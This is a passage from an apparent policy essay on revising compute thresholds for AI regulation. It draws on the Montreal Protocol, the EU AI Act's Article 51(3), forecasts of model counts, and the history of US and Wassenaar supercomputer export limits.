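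The usual reply is that none of this matters much if the aim is to find the most capable models. Epoch AI and its co-authors themselves expect frontier capabilities to keep appearing where the most compute is spent. Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and large teachers cost money, and the companies that can afford the most of one can usually afford the most of the others. A regulator who examined the ten largest training runs each year would probably find the best model, or one nearly as good.

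A model's official count can omit some of the compute that a company used to develop it. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models by distillation from a much larger one called Behemoth, which it did not release alongside them. Most of what made the smaller models good may have come from compute that the rules leave out of their totals. A regulator could still identify the larger model by its size if the law covers models that a company keeps for its own use. The Commission's guidelines cover some internal uses, such as those essential to a product, but don't make clear whether training other models counts.

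The reply therefore supports a trigger fairly well, and would better support one that also covered unreleased models. It supports a cap much less, because even if the developers that spend the most always produce the strongest models, that doesn't give inspectors a reason to think a model trained just below the limit is safe when it has learned from a good teacher model and can use plenty of compute at inference.

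## How the number can be revised, and in which direction

If new training methods change what a compute threshold stands for, the governments that agreed on it can still fix it by changing the number. This is slow under ordinary treaty law, because an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and most of them must first ratify it domestically. A few treaties have a faster procedure for changing numbers. The best known is in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

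### The Montreal Protocol's two tracks

The Protocol limits how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume. The parties can change those limits by adjustment or amendment, depending on the change they want.

An adjustment tightens or alters the controls on a chemical already on the list. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties have to try for consensus first. If that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the United Nations circulates it. No parliament has to ratify it. A government that won't accept the result has to leave the treaty, which takes a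 year's notice.

Adding a new chemical to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The parties used both procedures on the same day at a meeting in London in June 1990. The 1987 text had required developed countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half of the 1986 level by 1998. The London adjustment brought the 50% cut forward to 1995 and added cuts of 85% by 1997 and 100% by 2000. It took effect in March 1991. The London amendment, which added other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride, did not enter into force until August 1992, and then only for the countries that had ratified it. In November 1992 the parties adjusted the CFC schedule again and brought the end date forward to 1996.

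In practice the parties have made these decisions by consensus. The voting rule probably still matters, because a government that holds out knows it could be outvoted. Tacit acceptance has a similar effect in shipping treaties, where a technical change takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object.

An AI treaty could easily copy this procedure, but the Montreal parties had some advantages that the procedure did not give them. They always knew which way to move the number. A tonne of a given CFC did as much damage to the ozone layer in 1996 as in 1987, while changes in the evidence of harm and the supply of substitutes both supported deeper cuts. The Protocol has the parties reassess its controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels, which is often enough when the damage per tonne is constant. But if the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold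 a year, it falls 81-fold in four years.

The adjustment track also covers only a narrow class of changes. Lowering a compute limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP looks like an adjustment, but counting inference compute or treating synthetic data differently looks more like adding a chemical to the list, which the track does not cover. Those changes may matter just as much as moving the limit.

Voting on a compute limit would also be harder. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required that the two-thirds majority represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals, and the London amendment replaced that test with separate majorities of developing and other countries. Only a few countries host the largest training runs. If each country had one vote, a large majority with no frontier developers could lower the limit for the few that have them, and those few would be unlikely to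 join on such terms. If votes were weighted by computing capacity, one or two governments could block any change.

### The EU's power to change its threshold

On paper, the EU has an even quicker procedure. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives the threshold as an example of something the Commission can change without new legislation.

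The Commission changes the number through a delegated act, a binding rule that it writes under a power granted by the legislature. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the new number becomes law. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, and neither institution can rewrite the act. Either can also revoke the power, though that would not undo changes already in force. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

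A new threshold could become law within about six months of the Commission adopting it, but Article 51(3) sets no deadline or review interval. President Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to update its threshold "on a regular basis", but the figure was still 10^26 when President Trump revoked the order. Heim and Koessler thought regulators should check every couple of months whether such a number needed changing.

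Pressure on the Commission to revise the threshold began before the rules applied. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption that their models pose systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and wanted to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. Bertuzzi found that by April 2026 it had still not committed to an update.

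The European Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves when they amended the AI Act in July 2026, but they left it as it was. Their amending regulation rewords Article 97, which governs delegated acts, and keeps the Commission's power under Article 51(3) to change the number. The Commission seems not to have adopted any delegated act on the threshold as of early December 2026, three years after the negotiators settled on the figure.

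Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 with the old threshold still in place. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the office competes with private employers for scarce talent and plans to rely partly on a scientific panel and outside safety firms. The July amendments require that the AI Office get adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process.

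The Commission can soften the effects of an outdated threshold case by case. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and is free of the extra duties if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after an alert from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current. It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model below 10^25, and there seems to be no official announcement of such a decision.

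These exceptions take staff time for every model, so they work best when few models are near the threshold. The Commission's preferred method, technical dialogues with providers, is also labour-intensive. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them.

The EU's experience suggests that an easy procedure is not enough to get a threshold revised. The Commission had the legal power to change the number, the support of prominent experts and two large member states asking it to act, but it left the number unchanged. It's hard to know why from outside. A regulator may reasonably hesitate to change a threshold just as companies are preparing to comply with it. But the French and German case for raising the number was reportedly about the cost to domestic firms and had little to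 do with what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. A procedure for easily correcting a threshold can also be used to weaken it, so a cautious regulator might prefer to leave the number alone.

### Up or down

The Commission would also have had to decide what the threshold is for, because a threshold meant to follow the frontier has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Suppose both start at 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. By December 2024, the first threshold would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the second about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

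| December | Threshold that follows the frontier | Threshold that marks a fixed danger | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 2024 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 144 |
| 2026 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1,728 |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,700. A compromise halfway between them on a logarithmic scale would be about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the EU's current threshold. It would be far too low to single out the leaders, and also far too high to mark the level of danger that worried people in 2023.

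Better algorithms can be a reason to raise a threshold as well as to lower it. Once small companies and universities can train more capable models, a threshold lowered to keep covering the same capabilities would subject them to rules designed for very large companies, and the regulator would have to supervise them all. Heim and Koessler describe this as a possible regulatory dilemma.

Cheaper chips, unlike better algorithms, don't change what a given number of operations can produce. A model trained with 10^25 operations is as dangerous when training costs $2 million as when it costs $7 million. But more developers can afford to train one at the lower price, and a regulator may raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable. Heim and Koessler point out that doing so means accepting more risk. They think Article 51(3), which mentions "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason for updating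 the number, may reflect a misunderstanding on this point. The Article's other example is algorithmic improvement, so the Commission is legally required to consider two trends that can push the threshold in opposite directions, with no instruction on how to weigh them.

Regulators may also revise the threshold as they learn more about the models. Heim and Koessler see current thresholds as precautionary, since governments examine large models because they might be dangerous. If years of testing show that models trained with 10^25 FLOP are mostly harmless, the threshold should go up. This is probably their strongest reason for expecting it to rise. It applies much more to triggers than to caps, because a cap prevents the models above it from being trained and tested.

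Heim and Koessler share the Commission's reading that the Act's threshold moves with the frontier of AI development. They point out that the Act compares a model with "the most advanced" ones and gives no date for the comparison. If the legislators had meant the most advanced models of 2023 or 2024, they would presumably have named the year, since companies need to know which rules apply to them.

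Erben and colleagues base their target of the top 10 to 20 models on how many a regulator can examine properly. They suggest that the regulator estimate that number and set the threshold to catch that many models. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold reviewed every six months would have to allow for about a doubling before the next review. If the evaluations kept finding little risk, the regulator would raise the threshold further.

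They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would cover many older models along with the few new ones that are surprisingly capable. The regulator would then need another rule, such as a cut-off by development date, to exempt the older models. They would rather deal with the spread of dangerous capabilities to smaller models by other means. In the EU, those means include designation. A treaty would need an equivalent that works among countries that distrust each other.

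Erben and colleagues name two developments that would undermine their plan. Developers might get large improvements from later training that uses little compute instead of from bigger models, or algorithms might start to improve faster than training compute grows. They saw no sign of the first in 2025, although they also warn in the same study that reasoning models and synthetic data had weakened the link between compute and capability. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 looks like at least a mild case of the first development. Recent evidence from Anthropic might imply that methods at the leading companies now improve ninefold a year or more, which would already outpace a fourfold growth in compute. Regulators could still find the biggest models in either case, but a smaller model would be more likely to deserve attention.

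### How many models a fixed threshold catches

The clearest case for raising the EU's threshold comes from forecasts of how many models will exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects how much computation the world will use for AI, then divides it among models of different sizes.

Kumar and Manning assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a careful forecast (3.4) and the recent historical rate for training (6.3). They allocated 40% of this total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% afterwards. In past years, models trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute had used roughly 90% of training compute, and models trained with between a hundredth and a tenth had used most of the rest. Kumar and Manning assumed this pattern would continue. In their 1,000 simulations, the largest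 model used between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.

The table gives their median forecasts. The first three columns of numbers are running totals, and the last counts only new models released that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New that year, within tenfold of the largest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 2 | 15 |
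| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 10 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 27 | 15 |

The 90% interval for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 is 103 to 306. If the threshold is instead tied to the largest training run, the median stays at 14 to 16 models a year, with intervals ranging from 6 to 35.

Comparing 165 with 15 somewhat overstates the difference, because 165 is a running total and 15 counts only one year's releases. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 alone, which is still roughly three times as many as a threshold tied to the largest run would catch that year. A regulator whose duties continue after release would also have to deal with the running total.

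Raising the threshold tenfold would delay the problem by only about two years. The forecast for 10^26 at the end of 2027 (47 models) is almost the same as the one for 10^25 at the end of 2025 (45), and 10^27 reaches a similar count two years after 10^26 does. On these numbers, even the 10^26 threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended would by now cover more than their figure of 10 to 20 models, unless older models dropped out of the count.

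Kumar and Manning tested the forecasting method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals. This supports the method less than a test on new data would, because they had used data from the same years to build the model. The number of models within tenfold of the largest was above the median estimate in three of those four years, including 2021, when it was 19 against an estimate of 9.

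Epoch AI counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-April 2025, six of them released or identified in the previous two months. At three a month, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of that year, above the median forecast of 45 but within the interval of 32 to 64. The count is now twenty months old, so it can't confirm the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon cross the threshold, which is consistent with that forecast but also with many others.

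The number of models with legal duties could also differ from the forecast. It could be lower because some of these models never reach the EU market, and some generate only images or video and may fall outside the rules. But Epoch AI's database includes only models that meet some test of importance, and a company that heavily modifies a model can create what the law treats as a new one, so the number could also be higher. Erben and colleagues' own projections for August 2025 to August 2026 have confidence limits ranging from 25 to 2,007 models.

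With 77 models, the AI Office's 36 evaluators would have about two each, and with 165, between four and five. More models will also come fully into scope on 2 August 2027, the deadline for providers to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. If the Commission wants to spare older models that have fallen well behind the frontier, it would be sensible to do so before then.

### Letting the number move by itself

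A threshold tied to the largest training run can change without a vote. For example, the law might cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the reference model at the start of each three-month period, so that developers would at least know the rule for that quarter. Otherwise, a rival's announcement could change a model's legal status during its training, which may take two to six months.

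This kind of rule is easy to manipulate because one company's reported figure can change the threshold for everyone. Suppose the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a developer then reports a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and new models trained with compute between those two thresholds are no longer covered, including any the same developer was planning to release. A developer that wanted to burden its competitors could instead understate its largest run to keep the threshold low. Erben and colleagues warn about this kind of strategic disclosure and suggest that regulators could use the general growth trend among frontier models instead of a single record.

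A threshold that rises with a projected trend is harder to manipulate, but the projection can be wrong. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest of 2024 was GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25. A threshold scheduled to rise fourfold in 2024 would have done so even though the largest public training run was smaller than the year before.

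The US AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. By most accounts it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the effective threshold would have risen whenever a developer released a stronger open-weight model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it, so the mechanism was never tested.

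The logic suits export controls, since restricting a model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. It applies poorly to limits based on danger. Publishing a model that helps people make weapons does not make similar models safe, though it may make restricting them futile. The rule would also have given any company or government able to publish a very strong model some control over American export policy.

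Tying a cap to the largest run is worse still. If each year's cap is a tenth of the previous year's largest run, and everybody obeys, the cap will fall at least tenfold every year, whether or not the danger changes. A self-adjusting cap would need to fall with algorithmic progress instead, at a rate written into the treaty or measured by someone the parties trust. Published estimates of that rate vary too widely to safely write one into the treaty.

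### Reviews and expert bodies

Scheduled reviews give developers more certainty. Erben and colleagues suggest two a year, with published forecasts of the threshold so that companies can plan. But a known review date also lets a developer delay a model just above the threshold if it expects an increase, or hurry to start a run under the old limit if it expects a decrease. Companies can also time their disclosures, which provide most of the evidence a review needs. If a surprising advance came the week after a review, regulators would have to wait until the next review to change the threshold, unless the law allowed emergency changes.

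Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that watches the field continuously and can call for a change at any time. Such a body could build up its own knowledge and would depend less on what companies chose to submit for a meeting. They accept that developers might face an unexpected assessment after a sudden change. A company might also mislead the body by revealing an impressive capability at a convenient moment to get the threshold moved against a competitor, without ever releasing the model.

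The body's independence would be a bigger worry under a treaty than it is inside the EU. Governments would appoint its members, and the governments with the best experts are also the ones whose companies it would be judging. The Montreal Protocol's panels avoid some of this problem because they advise while the parties decide. This gives the experts less reason to slant their findings, but it means governments would again have to meet before new evidence could change the number.

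For a trigger, the most workable combination seems to be a regular review supported by an expert body, with a power to act in emergencies. Governments have raised earlier limits on computers many times in roughly this way. The speed of the decision matters more for a cap than for a trigger.

### The cost of delay

Suppose a danger-based limit is right when governments begin to revise it, and the revision takes L years. If g is again the factor by which the required compute falls each year, the old limit is too high by a factor of g^L when the new one takes effect. The new limit is too high by the same factor if governments set it at the number that was right when the revision began.

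The table applies this to four real delays. The last column is for a threshold meant to follow a frontier that grows fourfold a year, so a delay leaves the number too low.

| Delay | Years | Danger limit too high, g = 3 | Danger limit too high, g = 10 | Frontier threshold too low |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Longest objection period for an EU delegated act | 0.5 | 1.7× | 3.2× | 2× |
| 1990 Montreal adjustment, adoption to effect | 0.7 | 2.1× | 4.9× | 2.6× |
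| 1990 Montreal amendment, adoption to effect | 2.1 | 10× | 130× | 19× |
| EU threshold, unchanged since December 2023 | 3.0 | 27× | 1,000× | 64× |

The first three rows leave out the time needed to notice a problem, study it and agree on a proposal. For the Montreal adjustment, adding just the six months' notice raises the delay to about 1.2 years and the error at g = 3 to nearly fourfold. Improving defences would reduce all the danger figures.

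The interval between reviews adds to the error. If g is 3, reviews happen every six months, and each new number takes effect six months after its review, a danger limit would be about 1.7 times too high just after a new number takes effect and 3 times too high just before the next one does. With the Montreal Protocol's four-year review cycle and the eight-month delay of 1990, it would be about 170 times too high just before each new number takes effect.

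Governments can compensate for the delay in revising a limit by choosing the number they expect to need when it takes effect. If they expect the compute requirement to fall by a factor of f a year but it falls by g, the limit will be off by a factor of (g/f)^L after L years. Suppose they plan for a threefold annual fall, the actual fall is tenfold, and the revision takes as long as the 1990 amendment. The limit is then about 13 times too high, compared with 130 times if they had not planned for any fall. If they plan for a tenfold fall and the actual fall is threefold, the limit is 13 times too low, and a cap would forbid many harmless models. If the revision took six months, either mistake would leave the limit wrong by less than a factor of two.

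Delay can also do more lasting harm when the number has to come down than when it has to go up. If a reporting trigger is too low, developers file unnecessary reports and the regulator wastes time on them until the trigger is raised. But if a cap is too high, developers can legally train models that a lower cap would forbid. If one of them publishes such a model's weights, lowering the cap afterwards won't get them back.

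## What happened to earlier limits on computer performance

For more than thirty years, American companies have needed a licence to sell their fastest computers to China, Russia and some other countries. The rule applies to computers above a performance threshold, which the United States coordinates with other governments. This rule is the closest precedent for a compute threshold in a treaty. Officials raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002, changed the unit, and then raised it almost a hundredfold more.

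### An arrangement, not a treaty

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom, founded in 1949, to decide which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, explains that CoCom could stop a member from exporting a listed item. Supercomputers were fairly easy to control this way because only a few existed and American firms had made nearly all of them.

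CoCom ended in 1994 and was replaced in 1996 by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a political arrangement, not a treaty. Its members, 33 in 2002 and 42 by 2023, meet every December and revise a shared list of sensitive goods by consensus. Each government then makes its own licensing decisions under its own law. No member can veto another's sale, and a member may sell what another has just refused to sell. Russia was a member even while the United States was restricting computer sales to it.

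The United States and Japan had come to apply different limits even before Wassenaar. Japan was the other large maker of supercomputers, and in 1984 the two countries agreed to coordinate sales to third countries. In 1993 the United States raised the level under that agreement to 2,000 units without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own level only to 1,500.

### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

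Until 2006 the unit was MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. It measures speed, and manufacturers calculated it from a machine's specifications without running a program. An Intel 386, a common chip in personal computers around 1990, rates about 6 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson put new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000.

The rating depended mostly on the clock speed of the processors and left out how quickly they could fetch data from memory or pass results to one another. Officials, companies and academics concluded at a 1997 meeting that a machine's real performance could therefore differ from its rating by a factor of two. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported their conclusion in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000).

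In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP):

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the peak rate at which each processor adds and multiplies 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops). W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). A limit of 0.75 WT allows a non-vector machine 2.5 trillion operations per second but a vector machine only about 0.83 trillion.

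The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, gave two main reasons for the change. MTOPS counted the short-number operations that chipmakers had added for multimedia, which overstated the scientific capability of cheap machines by up to a factor of two. It also ranked those machines alongside the vector supercomputers that mattered more for national security. The weights were a rough correction, but they counted some operations more than others, which the EU's rules for training compute don't do.

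In the table below, the US figures from 1996 onward are the levels above which a sale to countries such as China, Russia and India needed a licence. The earlier US figures come from the general US definition of a high-performance computer.

| Date | US level | Wassenaar level |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start of 1993 | 195 MTOPS | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | – |
| January 1996 | 2,000 (military buyers), 7,000 (civilian) | – |
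| July 1999, announced | 6,500 (military), 12,300 (civilian) | – |
| Before August 2000 | 20,000 (civilian) | – |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (all buyers) | – |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | – |
| January 2002, announced | 190,000 | 28,000 |
| December 2005 | – | 0.75 WT |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | – |
| Before December 2011 | 1.5 WT | 1.5 WT |
| December 2011 | – | 3.0 WT |
| July 2012 | 3.0 WT | – |
| Before December 2021 | 29 WT | 29 WT |
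| December 2021 | – | 70 WT |
| March 2023 | 70 WT | – |

The rise to 70 WT seems to be the latest. MTOPS and WT don't convert at a fixed rate, so each needs its own doubling time. The American level rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS in about nine years, a factor of 974, or a doubling every eleven months. The Wassenaar level rose from 0.75 to 70 WT in sixteen years, a factor of 93, or a doubling every 29 months. The pace was uneven, and between August 2000 and January 2002 the American level doubled about every six months.

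The limit rose faster than chips improved because officials set it to match whole machines that they expected to be on sale soon, and those machines were gaining more processors as well as faster ones. Officials chose 28,000 MTOPS because an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 was due in early 2001, and 190,000 because that was roughly the rating of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

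The later increases followed the same logic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) justified the rise to 3.0 WT by citing the arrival of eight-core processors. Its *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that the limit rose to 70 WT because large commercial servers were approaching 29 WT and banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted more of them. The Wassenaar members left room for a few years' growth. The Bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications.

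### The Stanford framework

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, was the most careful attempt to base these levels on a principle. It rests on three premises: some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make it possible to control them.

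From these premises, Goodman and colleagues derived a range for the threshold. If T is the threshold, it should satisfy

U < T < M

U is the performance level below which governments can no longer control the spread of computers, because too many machines are in circulation and they are too small, cheap or easy to upgrade. M is the performance needed for the least demanding important military use that lies above U. A threshold below U would burden sellers and stop almost nobody. If the threshold were above M, the computers needed for that military use would be left uncontrolled. No threshold can work if no important military use lies above U.

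For mid-1995 they put U at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of weapons research uses starting at about 7,000 and another of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. That left a range of usable limits, from which a more cautious government could choose a lower one. In January 1996 the Clinton administration set the level for civilian buyers at 7,000.

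Goodman and colleagues expected U to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On those forecasts, uncontrollable computers would soon be fast enough for the least demanding uses in both groups. The framework allows for this by moving M to the next important use above U. They advised the government to list the uses that justified the controls and to delete each one when uncontrollable computers could do it at reasonable cost.

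That is sensible advice about what an export control can achieve, but it means the threshold rises whenever U does. A use that drops off the list may be as dangerous as before, and more countries can now pursue it. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military uses were already possible on uncontrollable machines or would be by 2000, and they warned the government not to "delude itself" that the policy was slowing those uses. They also recommended a review at least once a year, because past reviews had tended to happen only under industry pressure.

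### What the auditors found

GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) criticized both ends of the Stanford range. At the lower end, it found no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The Stanford study named factors such as size, price and numbers sold, but was vague about when they became decisive. For example, it said tracking might become difficult after anywhere from 200 to several thousand sales. It also judged the cost of control intolerable without estimating it.

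GAO concluded that countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign manufacturers without restrictions. This weakens the claim that controls only handed business to foreign rivals. It doesn't fully address the concerns of Goodman and colleagues, who also worried about American machines that change hands when their first owners replace them. Thousands of second-hand computers can be hard to trace even if no foreign company makes an equivalent.

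At the upper end, the study described American military uses but did not assess what other countries could do with such computers, although that was part of its task. Its principal author told GAO that the government lacked the data. The Energy Department finished a study of nuclear weapons in June 1998, two and a half years after the administration had raised the level. It found that fast computers would help China's programme most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had just gathered data from their own tests. A new nuclear state designing a simple bomb needed only personal computers. The danger posed by a computer of a given speed therefore depended heavily on who had it and what else they knew.

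In November 1997 Congress passed a law requiring the President to justify each increase in the limit, covering the availability of comparable machines abroad, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. The administration could not identify a clear danger level. The White House conceded in a July 1999 fact sheet, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for ECCN 3A981 with respect to controls on fingerprint analysis equipment*, that "no definitive line" separated levels of computing power by military usefulness.

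GAO found every justification it reviewed inadequate. The justification for the 28,000 MTOPS limit mentioned 22 military uses. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), a study the administration had, identified 172 that ran on computers up to that level.

The case for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS was probably the weakest. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the administration predicted that 32-processor servers would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten companies that would make them. By May, only Unisys was making them, and some of the others had no plans to, for lack of software and customers. The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose trade coalition had asked for the increase, and the Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply.

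Defense officials told GAO that the new level, 190,000 MTOPS, was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department report had found that 10,000 MTOPS, about a nineteenth of the new level, would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

The argument continued after the unit changed. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO could not work out why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over the alternatives. At that threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that military uses were too numerous and changing too fast for a complete analysis to be practical, and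 that exported computers became obsolete within three to six years. GAO answered that computers the Pentagon considers obsolete may still be useful to another country's military.

The Defense Department was probably right that nobody could list every use. But officials had to base the limit on something, and it was much easier to find out which machines were on sale than what China would do with one. A treaty that requires its parties to justify each new compute limit by the danger could have the same problem, because the requirement does little good if nobody can measure the danger.

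### How clusters got round the limit

The American rule applied to each machine separately, and this became its most serious weakness. A cluster is a group of networked computers with software that divides a task among them. GAO reported in 2000 that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licence level that August.

A four-processor computer mentioned in the same review was due that autumn and would rate about 24,000 MTOPS, so a company could export it to a civilian buyer in China without a licence. Three of them would total 72,000 MTOPS on paper, and a buyer could order them from different sellers without any single sale breaking the rule.

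The combined performance of a cluster's computers on paper overstates what the cluster can do, because the computers have to exchange results over a network. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a purpose-built machine. The State Department thought clusters were good enough for the vast majority of uses, and that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at writing the software clusters needed. Offices within the Defense Department also disagreed on this question.

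Clusters therefore seem to have weakened the limit without making it entirely useless. A country that had to build and run its own cluster needed time, money and expertise, and Goodman and colleagues saw some value in imposing this burden on a rival. The United States removed much of the burden when it raised the level to 190,000.

No alternative solved the problem. A much lower limit would have covered ordinary office computers. Engineers couldn't agree on what a processor was, so counting processors was not as simple an alternative to counting MTOPS as it sounded. Some experts suggested requiring a licence only for machines fast enough to join the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers. The threshold would then have moved automatically with the leading machines, regardless of what people could do with slower ones. GAO collected twelve ideas and found that most did not deal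 with clustering.

In its 2006 reform, the Bureau of Industry and Security largely gave up on controlling clusters made from ordinary parts, acknowledging that Chinese clusters of this kind were already on the Top500 list. It aimed the new formula at machines that a buyer could not easily assemble, such as vector supercomputers and clusters built with a manufacturer's proprietary technology.

### Force, observance and separation

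The export limit has stayed in force, even after CoCom ended and the unit for measuring performance changed. Frequent revisions helped it last by exempting machines before the burden on sellers became intolerable. By 2006 the President could raise the limit with only 60 days' notice to Congress.

The limit survived partly because it was easy to revise, but also because it was hard to abolish. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the computer controls, on the grounds that they had no meaningful standard, but kept them because the 1997 law required them. The House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal in 2003. Most Wassenaar members also wanted to remove computers from the shared list. The Commerce Department told GAO that the United States had opposed a European proposal to drop the MTOPS limit partly because American law required that unit.

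The law made the unit, MTOPS, much harder to change than the number. Presidents changed the control level seven times between 1993 and January 2002, but MTOPS remained in use for years after agencies and industry had agreed that it was no longer valid. Officials also did not update all the numbers together. One American licensing procedure exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less. When the main control level rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, every computer still controlled was too powerful to qualify for the exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" the exemption.

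It is harder to judge how well the limits were observed, but there were some clear violations. After the 1996 increase, 17 American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Russia refused to return the computers and moved them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiation. A distributor also allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, which later returned it. By January 2002 American officials had about 700 inspections outstanding in China, where the government controlled the schedule. Some were for computers that were by then too slow to need a licence.

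Raising the limit also meant that fewer exports needed a licence, so most exporters could comply easily, as with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

If the limit was meant to keep militarily useful computing from countries of concern, it failed the test of separation. By 2002 it separated machines that were widely available, or that officials expected to become so, from machines that were still rare. The best defence of the policy is the State Department's argument that little is lost by relaxing a control that can't stop anyone. That is a good argument for machines that really can't be controlled, but a poor one for lifting controls on a class of server that only one company in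 the world was making.

### How training compute differs

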